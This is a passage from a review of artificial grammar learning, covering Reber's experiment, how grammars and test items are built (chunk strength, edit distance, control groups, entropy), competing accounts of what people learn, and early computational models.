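# Artificial grammar learning: Reber's task, its successors, and what it measures in language models

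## Reber's experiment and the terms it uses

Artificial grammar learning is an experimental task in which people study strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. The American psychologist Arthur Reber introduced it in 1967. His participants did better than chance but could not say what the rules were. Reber called this implicit learning, and psychologists have disagreed ever since about whether the learning is really implicit. Researchers have also given the task to neural networks, including large language models.

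### The procedure

A session has two phases. In the first, participants memorise a set of letter strings, which they did with pen and paper in Reber's original version. The strings contain only consonants and look arbitrary, but they all come from one set of rules. The experimenter does not mention the rules, and participants think they are taking part in a memory study. *Artificial Grammar Learning and Its Neurobiology in Relation to Language Processing* (Uddén and Männel, 2018) describes the second phase in the standard format for adults. The experimenter tells participants that a complex system of rules produced the strings, without giving the rules, and asks them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

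The strings from the first phase are the study strings, and the new ones are the test items. Karpicke and Pisoni (2004) describe a common form of the test, in which half of the items are new grammatical strings and half are random strings of letters. Participants get no feedback during the test. When the experimenter questions them at the end, they cannot state the rules, and many believe they were guessing.

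Participants typically classify only about 70 per cent of the items correctly, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Answering "grammatical" to everything also gives 50 per cent, since half of the items are grammatical. On a test of 50 items, a guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. A score of 35 is nearly three standard deviations higher, and a guesser would reach it roughly once in 300 attempts. One participant might score 35 by luck, but if twenty participants average 35, they have learned something.

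Participants have not learned the whole grammar, though. Someone who knew all of it and applied it without mistakes would score 100 per cent. If a participant knows the answers to some items and guesses the rest with an even chance of being right, a score of 70 per cent corresponds to knowing 40 per cent of the answers and guessing the other 60 per cent.

### Miller, Chomsky and the question behind the task

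Before Reber, the psychologist George Miller had people memorise strings from an artificial grammar in 1958, in a line of work called Project Grammarama. Johnson (2006), in *Learnable Artificial Grammar Rules Are Only Learned Explicitly*, a doctoral thesis that is sharply critical of the later literature, calls it the grandmother of all such experiments. Miller found that people remember strings from a grammar more easily than random strings of letters. He explained this by recoding: learners notice which letters often occur together and store them as larger units, which leaves fewer things to remember. For example, a learner who has met several strings ending in XS can remember TPPPXS as "T, three Ps, the usual ending", but has to memorise PXTSPP letter by letter.

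Reber doubted the explanation. He reasoned that if people were working out a code of this kind and using it as a strategy, they should be able to describe it in some detail. His experiment therefore also tested two things that Miller had not: whether the knowledge would carry over to strings the participants had never seen, and whether they could describe it.

A larger argument about language lay behind this. Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues recount it in *Implicit Learning*, as Arthur Reber told it to them. (The two Rebers are different psychologists; from here on, "Reber" alone means Arthur.) Reber was a graduate student at Brown University when he met Miller by chance in the early 1960s. Miller, at Harvard, was then writing with the linguist Noam Chomsky about formal grammars, mathematical rule systems that generate sentences, as models of how people produce and understand language.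 Reber and Miller asked how anyone could acquire such grammars, if something like them underlies human language, since they seemed too complicated for a newborn to learn.

Chomsky's answer was that children are born with the core of grammar and do not learn it. One argument for this, as Johnson summarizes it, is that children hear grammatical sentences but are not given ungrammatical ones marked as such, and correct examples alone are not enough to learn the rules from. Reber wanted to show that they can be enough, so he used only grammatical strings as study items. In his *Foreword* (2015) to a book on language learning, he described the study as a deliberate counterweight to Chomsky's view, which he had thought deeply flawed at the time of the study, and as a miniature setting for examining how people learn natural languages.

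It is doubtful how much artificial grammars have in common with natural language. Letter strings have no meaning. Uddén and Männel count this among the task's strengths, because it lets researchers study the learning of structure on its own, and because no participant has prior practice in an invented language. They also point out that most artificial grammars have no word categories, such as noun and verb, and that many have no phrases nested inside larger phrases. Johnson goes further, arguing that artificial grammars soon proved to have little or no relation to the innate grammar that Chomsky had in mind. The experiment is stronger evidence about learning in general, and most later work has used it that way.

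### Why the rules had to be hard

Reber's experiment differed considerably from an already well-known way of studying how people learn rules. In the concept-learning experiments that Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published in 1956, participants looked at cards that varied in the shape, colour and number of their figures and in the number of borders. The experimenter told them at the start that he had a concept in mind, such as "red circles" or "three blue squares". After each card he told them whether it was an instance, and they wrote down their current hypothesis. They revised their hypotheses as they went, and by the end most could state the rule.

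Reber changed nearly all of this. His participants saw only positive instances, did not know there was a rule to look for, and were not told whether their answers were right. He also chose rules far more complex than "red circles". People would have noticed a simple rule while memorising, and a high test score would then have shown only that they could apply a rule they had noticed. Nobody is likely to work out Reber's rules deliberately in one session, so good performance has to come from some other source.

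Johnson's thesis is largely about a drawback of that choice. A grammar too complex to work out may also be too complex to learn in any other way, in which case people who score above chance must be using something less than the full grammar. Johnson complains that no researcher had checked whether people could learn the usual grammars even with plenty of time, ungrammatical examples and corrective feedback. In pilot studies for the thesis, with sessions of at most 45 minutes, people could learn only very simple rules, and in the main experiments the people who scored high could also state the rule. These points don't challenge Reber's finding that people classify better than chance, but they weaken the inference that those people had learned the rules.

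### A small grammar to work with

Reber's rules formed a finite-state grammar, which is a diagram of points, called states, joined by arrows that each carry a letter. You make a grammatical string by following any path of arrows from the start state to the end and writing down the letter on each arrow. Any string you can't make this way is ungrammatical.

Reber's own grammar is awkward to keep in one's head, so the examples here use a smaller one, the example grammar. It has eight arrows:

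| From | Letter | To |
|---|---|---|
| start | T | state 1 |
| start | V | state 2 |
| state 1 | P | state 1 |
| state 1 | X | state 3 |
| state 2 | P | state 2 |
| state 2 | X | state 4 |
| state 3 | S | end |
| state 4 | M | end |

Each P arrow is a loop that returns to the state it leaves, so a path can follow it any number of times or skip it. A grammatical string is therefore either T followed by any number of Ps and then XS, or V followed by any number of Ps and then XM.

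Checking a string means tracing it through the diagram. For TPXS, the T leads from the start to state 1, the P loops back to state 1, the X leads to state 3, and the S leads to the end, so the string is grammatical. TPXM follows the same path to state 3, but the only arrow from there carries an S, so the string is ungrammatical. Uddén and Männel illustrate Reber's grammar with VXR, which has a path through the diagram, and VRX, which has none because no arrow with an R leaves the state that V leads to.

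Six grammatical strings will serve throughout as the study strings:

- TXS, TPXS, TPPPXS
- VXM, VPXM, VPPPXM

A test could then include TPPXS and VPPXM, which are grammatical but new, along with TPPXM and VPPXS, which have the wrong endings.

The diagram is small, but it generates infinitely many strings because its loops can be repeated any number of times. Only two strings are grammatical at each length from three letters up. For example, the six letters T, V, P, X, S and M make 6⁵ = 7,776 five-letter strings, of which only TPPXS and VPPXM are grammatical.

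The example also shows why it is hard to learn a grammar from correct examples alone. The six study strings contain zero, one or three Ps, but never two. They fit the correct rule, which allows any number of Ps, but they fit equally well a rule that allows only zero, one or three, or a rule that allows every string of letters. Nothing in the study phase can rule out any of these, since ruling out the last, for instance, would take a string marked as ungrammatical. If people nonetheless accept TPPXS and reject TPPXM, they bring to the task some tendency to generalise in one way and not another. The main dispute in the field has been over what that tendency is.

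The example grammar is easier to work out than Reber's. Anyone who reads the two rows of study strings will probably notice that T goes with S and V with M, and be able to say so. That would make it a bad test of unconscious learning, and Reber used a harder grammar for this reason. The example is useful here because readers can check each claim by hand.

### What Reber meant by implicit

"Implicit learning" was the title of Reber's master's thesis at Brown in 1965, two years before the published experiment. In the *Foreword* he calls it a euphemism for "unconscious", a word he avoided because he did not want readers to think of psychoanalysis. For this task, the term has come to mean that people learn the structure without intending to, since they were only trying to memorise, and that they cannot say what they have learned. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that the learner can state, or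 at least knows that he has.

Reber's task was meant to separate what people can do with a structure from what they can report about it. The two usually go together, as they did for Bruner's participants, but Reber claimed that they need not. For example, two hypothetical participants might both reject the string TPPXM. One explains that strings beginning with T have to end in S, while the other can say only that it looked wrong, even when pressed. Their answers on the test are identical, but in Reber's view only the second has learned implicitly.

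The second participant knows that something is wrong with the string, and may be quite sure of it, so he is aware in one sense. Reber later distinguished epistemic awareness, which is knowing what one knows, from functional awareness, which is knowing that one knows. His example was ordinary speech, where people are confident that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to name the rule it breaks. He thought that in many experiments on implicit learning, epistemic awareness is low or absent while functional awareness may be high. The claim that participants learn "without awareness" can therefore be true for one kind of awareness and false for the other, and whether an experiment supports it depends on which kind the experimenter measured.

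Reber's view was also milder than the label suggests in two other ways. By his own account, he had believed from the beginning that everything interesting people do mixes implicit and explicit operations, so he did not think the task captures a purely unconscious process. He also came to regret the word "rule", which he said had caused him no end of trouble. He later described what people learn as patterns of covariation, meaning which elements of the material tend to occur together. In the example grammar, T at the front and S at the end covary perfectly, and so do V and M. A learner could be sensitive to this without having in mind anything like the diagram of states and arrows.

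Some of Reber's critics would accept that much but deny that the knowledge is unconscious. Perruchet and Pacteau, in *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990), found that explicit knowledge of which letter pairs had occurred in the study strings appeared to be enough to explain scores on a standard test. Participants who cannot state the grammar may still be able to say which pairs look familiar, so asking them for "the rules" can miss the knowledge they are using.

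### Giving the task to a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that govern the computation, until its predictions are good. To produce text, a program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A model can also use examples in its prompt, the text that a user supplies, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For artificial grammar learning, the prompt contains the study strings, followed by a test item and a request to classify it. In direct answering, the model classifies the item at once. It may instead write out some reasoning first, called a chain-of-thought, such as a remark that the strings starting with T all end in S.

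The procedure is close to Reber's, but some of what made his experiment interesting does not carry over easily. His participants had to rely on memory during the test, whereas the model still has the study strings in its prompt when it computes its answer. The participants also did not know at first that there were rules, and a prompt that asks for a classification usually reveals this. It is not obvious what learning "without intending to" would mean for a program.

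A score alone does not show what a person or a model has learned. Suppose that half the test items are grammatical and the other half are random strings of the six letters. A participant who knows only that every study string begins with T or V will accept all the grammatical items and reject about two thirds of the random ones. That gives 83 per cent correct, more than people usually achieve, even though the participant has no idea how the strings end and could explain the method in a sentence. What above-chance classification shows about a person therefore depends on what knowledge produced it and whether the person was aware of that knowledge. For a language model, the first question is the same, and the second becomes how its answers relate to the reasoning it writes down and the rules it states when asked.

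## How the grammars, study strings and test items are made

A participant who knows only how the study strings begin can do well when the ungrammatical test items are random strings, but does no better than chance when those items begin correctly and break the grammar later. The experimenter chooses which errors the items contain, and many disputes about what people learn in this task began as disputes about that choice.

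### From a grammar to study and test strings

Experimenters seldom invent a new grammar. *Does complexity matter* (Schiff and Katan, 2014) collected 56 experiments from 38 publications and found that they used only ten grammars, four of which account for 45 of the experiments. Even strings of consonants can mean something to participants. *Learning artificial grammars* (Kinder and Assmann, 2000) repeated an American experiment with students in Marburg and replaced every T with an F because some of the original strings contained well-known German abbreviations.

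Because loops allow strings of any length, the experimenter sets a minimum and maximum length and lists every grammatical string within those limits. *Sleep Promotes the Extraction of Grammatical Rules* reports 569 strings of 5 to 12 letters for a grammar that uses five letters. The example grammar yields only 16 in the same range. With limits of three and six letters, it yields the six study strings plus TPPXS and VPPXM, eight in all.

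Some experimenters then pick the study strings from the list at random, while others hold back a whole class of strings for the test. *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning* used the second method, with sequences of abstract shapes instead of letters. Its study phase included every grammatical sequence except those with five elements, and participants saw each of the eight remaining sequences eight times. The six study strings used here come from the same kind of split, which leaves out strings of length five.

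A more typical experiment has about 20 study strings and 30 to 50 test items. Knowlton and Squire (1996), *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific*, used 23 study strings and 32 test items, two to six letters long. Rolf Reber (a third psychologist of that name) and Perruchet (2003), *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, used 20 study strings and 40 test items, three to eight letters long. A list in Dienes (1992), *Connectionist and Memory-Array Models of Artificial Grammar Learning*, has 20 study strings and 50 test items, and participants judged every item twice.

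Test items are supposed to be new, but experimenters have not always followed this rule. Five of the 25 grammatical test items in Dienes's list are also study strings. A participant who recognised those five and guessed at the other 45 items would average 27.5 correct answers out of 50, or 55 per cent, without having learned anything that applies to new strings.

### Ungrammatical items

An ungrammatical item can be a random string of the grammar's letters, such as PXTSPP. More often, the experimenter alters a grammatical string. Replacing one letter of TPPXS at random might give TPMXS. Dropping the first letter gives PPXS, which has an illegal start, and dropping the last gives TPPX, which has an illegal end. The experimenter can also choose a change that leaves only familiar pieces, in an order the grammar does not allow. TPPXM, for example, begins like one study string and ends like another.

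Test scores depend a good deal on the mix of mistakes in the ungrammatical items. Two laboratories tested 132 people on the list in Dienes, and the participants averaged about 63 per cent correct. All 20 study strings begin with M or V, and eight of the 25 ungrammatical items begin with some other letter. Rejecting those eight and accepting everything else gives 33 right out of 50, or 66 per cent. A participant who also knew that the study strings open only with MT, MV or VX would reject five more ungrammatical items and score 76 per cent. This does not show that participants judged the items by their opening letters, and they may well have combined several partial cues. But an average of 63 per cent on this test is not, by itself, evidence that anyone learned what happens after the second letter.

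### Chunk strength

Other cues are harder to spot by reading through a list, so researchers calculate them. The most common measure is chunk strength. A chunk is a run of two letters (a bigram) or three letters (a trigram) inside a string, and the chunk strength of a test item is the average number of times its chunks occurred in the study strings:

chunk strength = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / k

k is the number of chunks in the item, and each f is the number of times one of those chunks occurred in the study strings. A string of L letters has L − 1 bigrams and L − 2 trigrams, so a five-letter item has seven chunks. Forkstam (2008) credits the measure to Knowlton and Squire and to Meulemans and Van der Linden, and says it was meant to control and test for reliance on familiar fragments.

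With the six study strings (TXS, TPXS, TPPPXS, VXM, VPXM and VPPPXM), the items above come out as follows:

| Test item | Its chunks, with their counts in the study strings | Chunk strength |
|---|---|---|
| TPPXS (grammatical) | TP 2, PP 4, PX 4, XS 3, TPP 1, PPX 2, PXS 2 | 18/7 = 2.57 |
| TPPXM (wrong ending) | TP 2, PP 4, PX 4, XM 3, TPP 1, PPX 2, PXM 2 | 18/7 = 2.57 |
| TPMXS (one random change) | TP 2, PM 0, MX 0, XS 3, TPM 0, PMX 0, MXS 0 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
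| PPXS (illegal start) | PP 4, PX 4, XS 3, PPX 2, PXS 2 | 15/5 = 3.00 |
| TPPX (illegal end) | TP 2, PP 4, PX 4, TPP 1, PPX 2 | 13/5 = 2.60 |
| PXTSPP (random) | PX 4, PP 4, the other seven 0 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

TPMXS scores low because the new M creates two letter pairs, PM and MX, that no study string contains, so a participant can reject it without knowing the grammar. Most one-letter changes create unfamiliar pairs in this way. Each of the five letters in TPPXS can be replaced by five others, and 22 of the 25 possible changes produce at least one unfamiliar pair. (The exceptions are VPPXS, PPPXS and TPPXM.) A participant or language model that rejected only strings with unfamiliar pairs would score about 94 per cent on a test of grammatical strings and random one-letter changes of this sort.

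Every bigram and trigram in TPPXM occurs in the study strings, and exactly as often as the corresponding chunk of TPPXS, so knowledge of chunks cannot separate the two. To tell them apart, a participant has to connect the first letter, T, with the last. People are bad at judging items made of familiar pieces. In one experiment in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, participants judged ungrammatical strings of valid bigrams in invalid places extremely poorly, though still better than chance.

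PPXS and TPPX have higher chunk strength than the grammatical string they come from, even though both can be rejected by looking at how the study strings begin and end. Some researchers therefore also calculate chunk strength separately for the beginnings and ends of strings, as in *Implicit structured sequence learning*. This works for PPXS, because no study string begins with PP, but not for TPPXM, because two study strings begin with TP and three end with XM, the same number that end with XS.

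### Similarity to whole study strings

A participant might also remember entire study strings and accept whatever resembles one of them. One measure of this resemblance is edit distance, the smallest number of letter insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one string into another. TPPXS is one edit from TPXS because it only adds a P. TPPXM is two edits from its nearest study string. Turning VPXM into TPPXM, for instance, requires replacing the V with a T and inserting a P.

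Edit distance separates TPPXS from TPPXM, which chunk strength could not do. Someone who accepts anything within one edit of a remembered string will accept TPPXS and reject TPPXM, and so will appear to have learned which endings go with which beginnings. But they will also wrongly accept TPMXS, because deleting its M leaves TPXS. A participant who relies on chunks will correctly reject TPMXS but wrongly accept TPPXM. A test with only one kind of ungrammatical item therefore cannot show whether a participant relies on chunks or on memory for whole strings, and matching items on chunk strength alone does not rule out the latter.

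The two measures are easy to confuse. In a 1992 experiment, Vokey and Brooks varied the similarity of test items to particular study strings independently of their grammaticality, and found that both affected people's judgements. Knowlton and Squire report that the similar items also contained more of the frequent chunks. In a 1994 study, they made chunk strength equal for similar and dissimilar items, and the effect of similarity disappeared.

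### Crossing grammaticality with chunk strength

In an ordinary test, grammatical items have higher chunk strength than ungrammatical ones, because ungrammatical items tend to contain chunks that never occurred in the study phase. A high score could therefore reflect knowledge of the grammar or familiarity with the chunks. Experimenters can separate the two by using equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical items and giving half of each high chunk strength and half low.

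The example grammar is too small for such a design. Every new string it generates has a chunk strength of at least 2.57, so none could serve as a grammatical item with low chunk strength. Larger grammars have arrows that the study strings rarely use, and new strings that pass through those arrows are grammatical but unfamiliar.

Knowlton and Squire built a test of this kind with eight items in each group. The average chunk strength was 7.2 for the grammatical items and 7.0 for the ungrammatical ones. The experiment compared patients with amnesia to 18 people without memory disorders, and the latter accepted the following percentages of items as grammatical:

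| | High chunk strength | Low chunk strength |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Ungrammatical | 54.9 | 28.1 |

Chunk strength had almost no effect on how often participants accepted grammatical items, but a large effect on how often they accepted ungrammatical ones. They judged 67 per cent of items correctly when chunk strength was low and 55 per cent when it was high. They still accepted more grammatical items than ungrammatical ones (63.5 against 41.5 per cent), and Knowlton and Squire took this as a sign that participants knew something beyond the frequency of chunks.

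That inference holds only if the grammatical and ungrammatical items differed in nothing else that participants could have noticed, which is very hard to arrange. Knowlton and Squire checked whether the kind of mistake mattered. Some of their ungrammatical items contained illegal chunks, while others had legal chunks in illegal places. Among items with high chunk strength, the 18 participants accepted 42.6 per cent of the first kind and 60.0 per cent of the second. The gap was about as large among items with low chunk strength, so the kind of mistake had an effect separate from that of chunk strength. Kinder and Assmann add that the grammatical and ungrammatical items also differed in how many entirely new chunks they contained, so participants may simply have rejected strings with something new in them.

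Meulemans and Van der Linden ran a similar design in 1997 and controlled for new chunks as well. Johnstone and Shanks then found, as Kinder and Assmann report, that the grammatical items still had an advantage: more of their chunks stood in positions where the same chunks had stood in the study strings. The example grammar shows what this means. In TPPXS, the chunk PX begins at the third letter. It occurs four times in the study strings but always begins at the second or fourth letter, so it is an old chunk in a new position. When Johnstone and Shanks analysed the answers, they found that participants had relied mainly on whether chunks stood in new positions. (TPPXS and TPPXM are equal on this measure too, with three of seven chunks in old positions.)

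Kinder and Assmann conclude that no experimenter can balance every surface feature that might matter. They prefer multiple regression, which Johnstone and Shanks had introduced to this field. It estimates how much each of several features contributes to a participant's answers when all of them vary at once. If grammaticality still predicts the answers after controlling for chunk strength, novelty, position and the other features, knowledge of rules could explain the remaining effect. This seems to be an improvement because it does not require a perfectly balanced set of items, but, as with balancing, researchers can only include the features they have thought of.

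### Why untrained control groups mislead

Some features of test items influence the judgements of people who have never seen a study string. If these features are more common among the grammatical items, guessing does not give 50 per cent correct, and the usual 50 per cent baseline is wrong. Reber and Perruchet argue that giving the same test to an untrained group and comparing its scores with the trained group's is not a sound way to correct for this.

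They found 16 untrained groups in the literature and in their own experiments. The groups averaged 50.4 per cent, as expected, but individual groups scored from 45 to 60. In Reber and Perruchet's first experiment, untrained students rejected strings with a doubled letter, apparently because they thought the pattern was too obvious to be the difficult rule the experimenter had in mind. They also preferred strings with few different letters. Five features of this kind, together with grammaticality, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often untrained students accepted an item. They accounted for about one third among students who had studied grammatical strings, and those students showed no aversion to doubled letters.

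This last result makes the comparison misleading. Subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's makes sense if training adds knowledge while leaving the old biases in place. Reber and Perruchet call this the additivity assumption, and their data contradict it. Suppose a test consists of the grammatical strings TPPXS and VPPXM and the ungrammatical strings TPMXS and VPSXM. An untrained person who rejects doubled letters gets all four wrong. A trained person who has learned only that doubled letters are allowed, and otherwise guesses, gets half of them right. The difference is 50 percentage points, even though neither person knows anything about which letters can follow which.

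In one of Meulemans and Van der Linden's experiments, the trained group scored 53.6 per cent and the untrained group 45.1, a significant difference. Reber and Perruchet used the bias they had measured in their own students to predict that untrained people would score about 47 per cent on those items. The choice of test items therefore probably explains most of the untrained group's shortfall from the chance score of 50 per cent, and the trained group scored only 3.6 points above chance.

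Dienes and Altmann (2003), in *Measuring learning using an untrained control group*, replied that the comparison does not need the additivity assumption. In their view, learning usually means replacing one set of biases with another, and a person has learned something if the new set agrees better with the grammar than the old one did. What the person has learned depends on one's theory, and one finds out by looking at which items people accept. Perruchet and Reber (2003), in *Why untrained control groups provide invalid baselines*, answered with an invented grammar whose only rule is that the middle of three letters must be T or L. They assumed that untrained people reject strings with doubled letters, and wrote three tests that differed only in the positions of a few irrelevant letters. The same untrained people would score 40, 50 and 60 per cent on these tests. If a trained group had learned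 nothing about the middle letter and scored 50 per cent on each, the comparison would show learning on the first test, none on the second and a loss on the third.

Perruchet and Reber seem to have the stronger argument about whether people learned anything about the grammar, since doubled letters have no connection with their invented rule. Dienes and Altmann are right that the biases of untrained people are worth knowing. The dispute matters when the effect is five points, but matters little when trained participants score 65 or 70 per cent, well outside the range of untrained groups.

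Reber and Perruchet recommend giving the control group training that is as similar as possible, for example on the study strings with their letters scrambled. In their second experiment, this training removed the bias against doubled letters. Students who had studied grammatical strings got 55.3 per cent right, those who had studied scrambled strings 53.9, and those who had studied completely random strings 59.2, and none of the differences between these three groups was significant. Only the untrained group, at 48.8 per cent, did reliably worse than the group that had studied grammatical strings, so an experimenter who compared only those two groups would have concluded that people learned the grammar.

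A neater solution is the crossover design from Redington and Chater's *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning* (1996), which Perruchet and Reber also acknowledge. Two groups study strings from different grammars and then take the same test. One group might study the six strings used here, while the other studies the same strings with the endings exchanged (TXM, VXS and so on). Both then judge TPPXS, VPPXM, TPPXM and VPPXS. Each item is grammatical for one group and ungrammatical for the other, so a general preference for some kind of string cannot raise the combined score.

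### Measuring the complexity of a grammar

Scores also depend on the grammar, and comparing experiments requires some measure of how complicated each grammar is. Schiff and Katan used topological entropy, which Bollt and Jones had applied to artificial grammars in 2000. It measures how fast the number of possible sequences grows as they get longer:

h = limit of ln(wₙ)/n as n goes to infinity

Here wₙ is the number of different sequences of n symbols that the grammar allows. Strings can follow each other indefinitely, separated by a gap that counts as a symbol. In the example grammar, once a string has reached its run of Ps, the next letter is either another P, after which the options are the same, or an X, followed by a fixed last letter, a gap and a free choice between T and V. The number of ways to continue for n symbols is therefore wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + 2wₙ₋₄. In the long run, each additional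 symbol multiplies this number by about 1.54, whose natural logarithm is 0.43. The same method gives 0.602 for Reber's 1967 grammar, which matches Schiff and Katan's table. Their ten grammars range from 0.56 to 0.916, so the example grammar is simpler than any of them.

Schiff and Katan's software needs a fixed number of preceding letters to determine the current place in the diagram. For a few published grammars, even ten letters were not enough, so Schiff and Katan left those grammars out. The software would also fail on the example grammar, because after ten Ps it could not determine whether the string began with T or V.

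People did worse on more complex grammars, as measured by entropy. The correlation between entropy and the percentage of correct answers was −0.40 across the 56 experiments and −0.85 across the ten grammars, using the average score for each grammar. The article swaps the labels on these two correlations, but the averages in its table reproduce the −0.85 across grammars. In an analysis that gave more weight to the more precise experiments, the correlation was −0.316, so entropy accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores. The number of test items had no significant effect.

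The figure of −0.85 makes the relationship look tighter than it is, because averaging hides how much results vary between experiments with the same grammar. Twelve experiments used the grammar from Knowlton and Squire's study, which has an entropy of 0.74, and their scores range from 49 to 67 per cent. The most complex grammar was used in only two experiments, both with children aged five to seven, who scored exactly at chance. Without that grammar, the correlation across grammars weakens to about −0.75. Schiff and Katan found that adults did better than children, but the difference was no longer significant once they took entropy into account. Complexity rather than age may have held the children back, but the two overlap too much in these data to be sure.

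Some of the scores are also not quite comparable. The table lists 63.5 per cent for Knowlton and Squire's participants, but that is how often they accepted grammatical items. Across grammatical and ungrammatical items together, they were right 61 per cent of the time. Another problem is that entropy describes only the grammar, while participants see a small sample of its strings. Schiff and Katan cite experiments in which Jamieson and Mewhort separated the two and found that the amount of repetition and regularity within the strings predicted how well people did, while the regularity of the grammar did not. If that is true in general, an experimenter could make the same grammar easier or harder to learn by choosing different strings from it.

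## What people learn from the strings: rules, fragments or remembered examples

Jamieson and Mewhort's result suggests that people may not learn the grammar. Psychologists have defended three accounts of what people learn. Suppose someone has memorised the six study strings and correctly accepts TPPXS. On Reber's rule account, she has abstracted at least part of the structure behind the strings, and TPPXS fits it. On the fragment account, she has learned pairs and triples of letters, and all those in TPPXS are familiar. On the exemplar account, she remembers whole strings, and TPPXS looks like TPXS.

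All three accounts predict above-chance scores on an ordinary test. The more useful experiments are those where they predict different answers.

### Anagrams and the rule account

Reber long relied on an experiment that he and Lewis published in 1977. After the study phase, participants had to arrange the scrambled letters of grammatical strings they had not seen into an acceptable order. Reber and Lewis counted how often each letter pair occurred in the solutions. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 with the pair frequencies in the full set of strings from the grammar, but only 0.04 with those in the study strings. Reber concluded that people had acquired something deep and abstract, rather than just the pair frequencies in the strings they studied.

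*Synthetic Grammar Learning* gives two simpler explanations for the anagram result. Most letter pairs appeared about equally often in the study strings (the variance of their frequencies was roughly a ninth of that in the full set), so those frequencies could not correlate strongly with anything. The anagrams also came from strings that the experimenters had held back, so letters that were rare in the study phase were common in the anagrams. For example, someone who has studied only TXS and TPXS and must rearrange the letters of TPPPPPXS has to write the pair PP. The grammar produces PP often but neither study string contains it, so the solution will resemble the grammar whatever the person has learned. These objections seem strong enough to set the anagram result aside. The better evidence for the rule account comes from transfer to new letters.

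### Learning from pairs alone

In the first experiment of *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau tested the fragment account by having 30 students study letter pairs instead of strings. The students spent ten minutes on a list of 51 pairs, which contained each pair in about the same proportion as the 20 usual study strings but did not show how pairs combine into strings. Another 59 students studied the strings. Everyone then judged the same 50 test items twice.

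Students who had studied strings got 63.3 per cent right when the instructions steered them away from looking for rules, and 60.2 per cent when the instructions encouraged them to look. Students who had studied pairs of letters got 57.2 per cent. However, eight of the test items begin with an illegal letter, and students who had seen only pairs could not know which letters may begin a string. Without those items, the students who had studied strings scored 59.3 per cent and those who had studied pairs scored 61.0 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

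Knowledge of pairs is therefore enough to produce an ordinary score, but people who study strings may get their scores in a different way. Students in the pairs group knew from their instructions that half of the test strings contained only pairs from their list, so they knew what to check, while the others had to find a basis for their answers themselves.

The second experiment, which bears more directly on people who study strings, used two kinds of ungrammatical item. Some contained a pair that the grammar never produces, such as TPMXS. Others contained only legal pairs but had one in the wrong place, such as TPPXM. Perruchet and Pacteau scored people by the percentage of ungrammatical items they rejected minus the percentage of grammatical items they wrongly rejected, so guessing gives zero. The score was 19.6 for illegal pairs and 7.0 for misplaced ones, while students who had studied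 random strings scored close to zero on both.

If people had learned only which letter pairs are allowed, they would have scored zero on misplaced pairs. They scored above zero, so they must have learned a little more. Most of this extra knowledge seems to have been about how strings begin. The score was 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came later, although the items also differed in other ways. Defenders of the fragment account can explain this by assuming that people also learn something about position, which makes the account more plausible but harder to refute.

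### Whole strings in memory

Brooks proposed in 1978 that people classify a new string by its resemblance to particular strings they remember. The main evidence is his work with Vokey on similarity to study strings, but the effect of similarity vanished when Knowlton and Squire controlled for chunk strength. Redington and Chater point out that Knowlton and Squire did not repeat this control with changed letters, so resemblance to whole strings might still matter in that case. People probably also rely more on memory for whole strings when they rehearse a few strings many times than when they study twenty for ten minutes.

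Knowlton and Squire found that people with amnesia classify strings about as well as people without memory disorders, even though they are much worse at recognising which strings they studied. Because people with amnesia have great difficulty remembering recent events, this suggests that classification doesn't depend on recalling the study strings. The patients also did about as well as the comparison group when the test used new letters.

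These results make it unlikely that people classify by deliberately recalling study strings, but they are weaker evidence against the broader idea that classification relies on stored examples. Recognising a study string requires telling it apart from new strings that closely resemble it, whereas classifying an item may only require detecting its faint resemblance to many study strings at once. A damaged memory could therefore be too poor for recognition but still good enough for classification.

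### Which strings people find hard

The accounts also make predictions about individual test items. Dienes used these predictions to compare two families of computer models on 50 items that 132 people had judged. A satisfactory model had to get at least 65 per cent right, as the best group of participants did. The strings that were hard for people also had to be hard for the model, both among the grammatical items and among the ungrammatical ones.

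Memory-array models implement the exemplar account by storing all 20 study strings and comparing each test item with every one of them. Medin and Schaffer's version compares strings position by position and multiplies their similarity by a small number, such as 0.1, for each mismatch. An item that differs from a study string in two positions therefore has a similarity of 0.01 to it. The model adds up the similarities and is more likely to accept items with a high total. Hintzman's MINERVA 2 instead weights the stored strings by their similarity to the item, blends them into a composite, and compares the composite with the item.

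The connectionist models are small neural networks that keep no separate record of any string. In the simplest one, each unit stands for one letter in one position, such as "T in first place", and has an activation a of 1 if the string has that letter there and 0 if not. Connections with adjustable weights w link every unit to every other, and the network predicts each unit from the rest:

oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ

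Here oᵢ is the predicted activation of unit i. After each study string, a learning rule changes the weights. Dienes tried two:

- Hebb rule: Δwᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ
- delta rule: Δwᵢⱼ = r(aᵢ − oᵢ)aⱼ

The Hebb rule strengthens a connection whenever two letters occur together. The delta rule changes the connection in proportion to the prediction error, scaled by a small learning rate r, so the connection stops growing once the network predicts the letter correctly. At test, the more closely the network's predictions match a string's letters, the more likely it is to accept the string.

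Dienes also varied whether the network predicts a letter from only the earlier letters or from all the others in the string, and whether the units stand for single letters only or for pairs as well. The table shows the results for the main types. The delta-rule figures are for networks trained until their weights settled. A correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant.

| Model | Per cent correct | Correlation with people's difficulty, grammatical items | The same, ungrammatical items |
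|---|---|---|---|
| Medin and Schaffer, two best versions | 71 to 78 | −0.14 to −0.08 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| MINERVA 2, two best versions | 72 to 73 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Hebb rule, better coding | 67 to 83 | −0.26 to −0.19 | 0.44 to 0.54 |
| Delta rule, earlier letters only | 67 to 73 | −0.17 to 0.02 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
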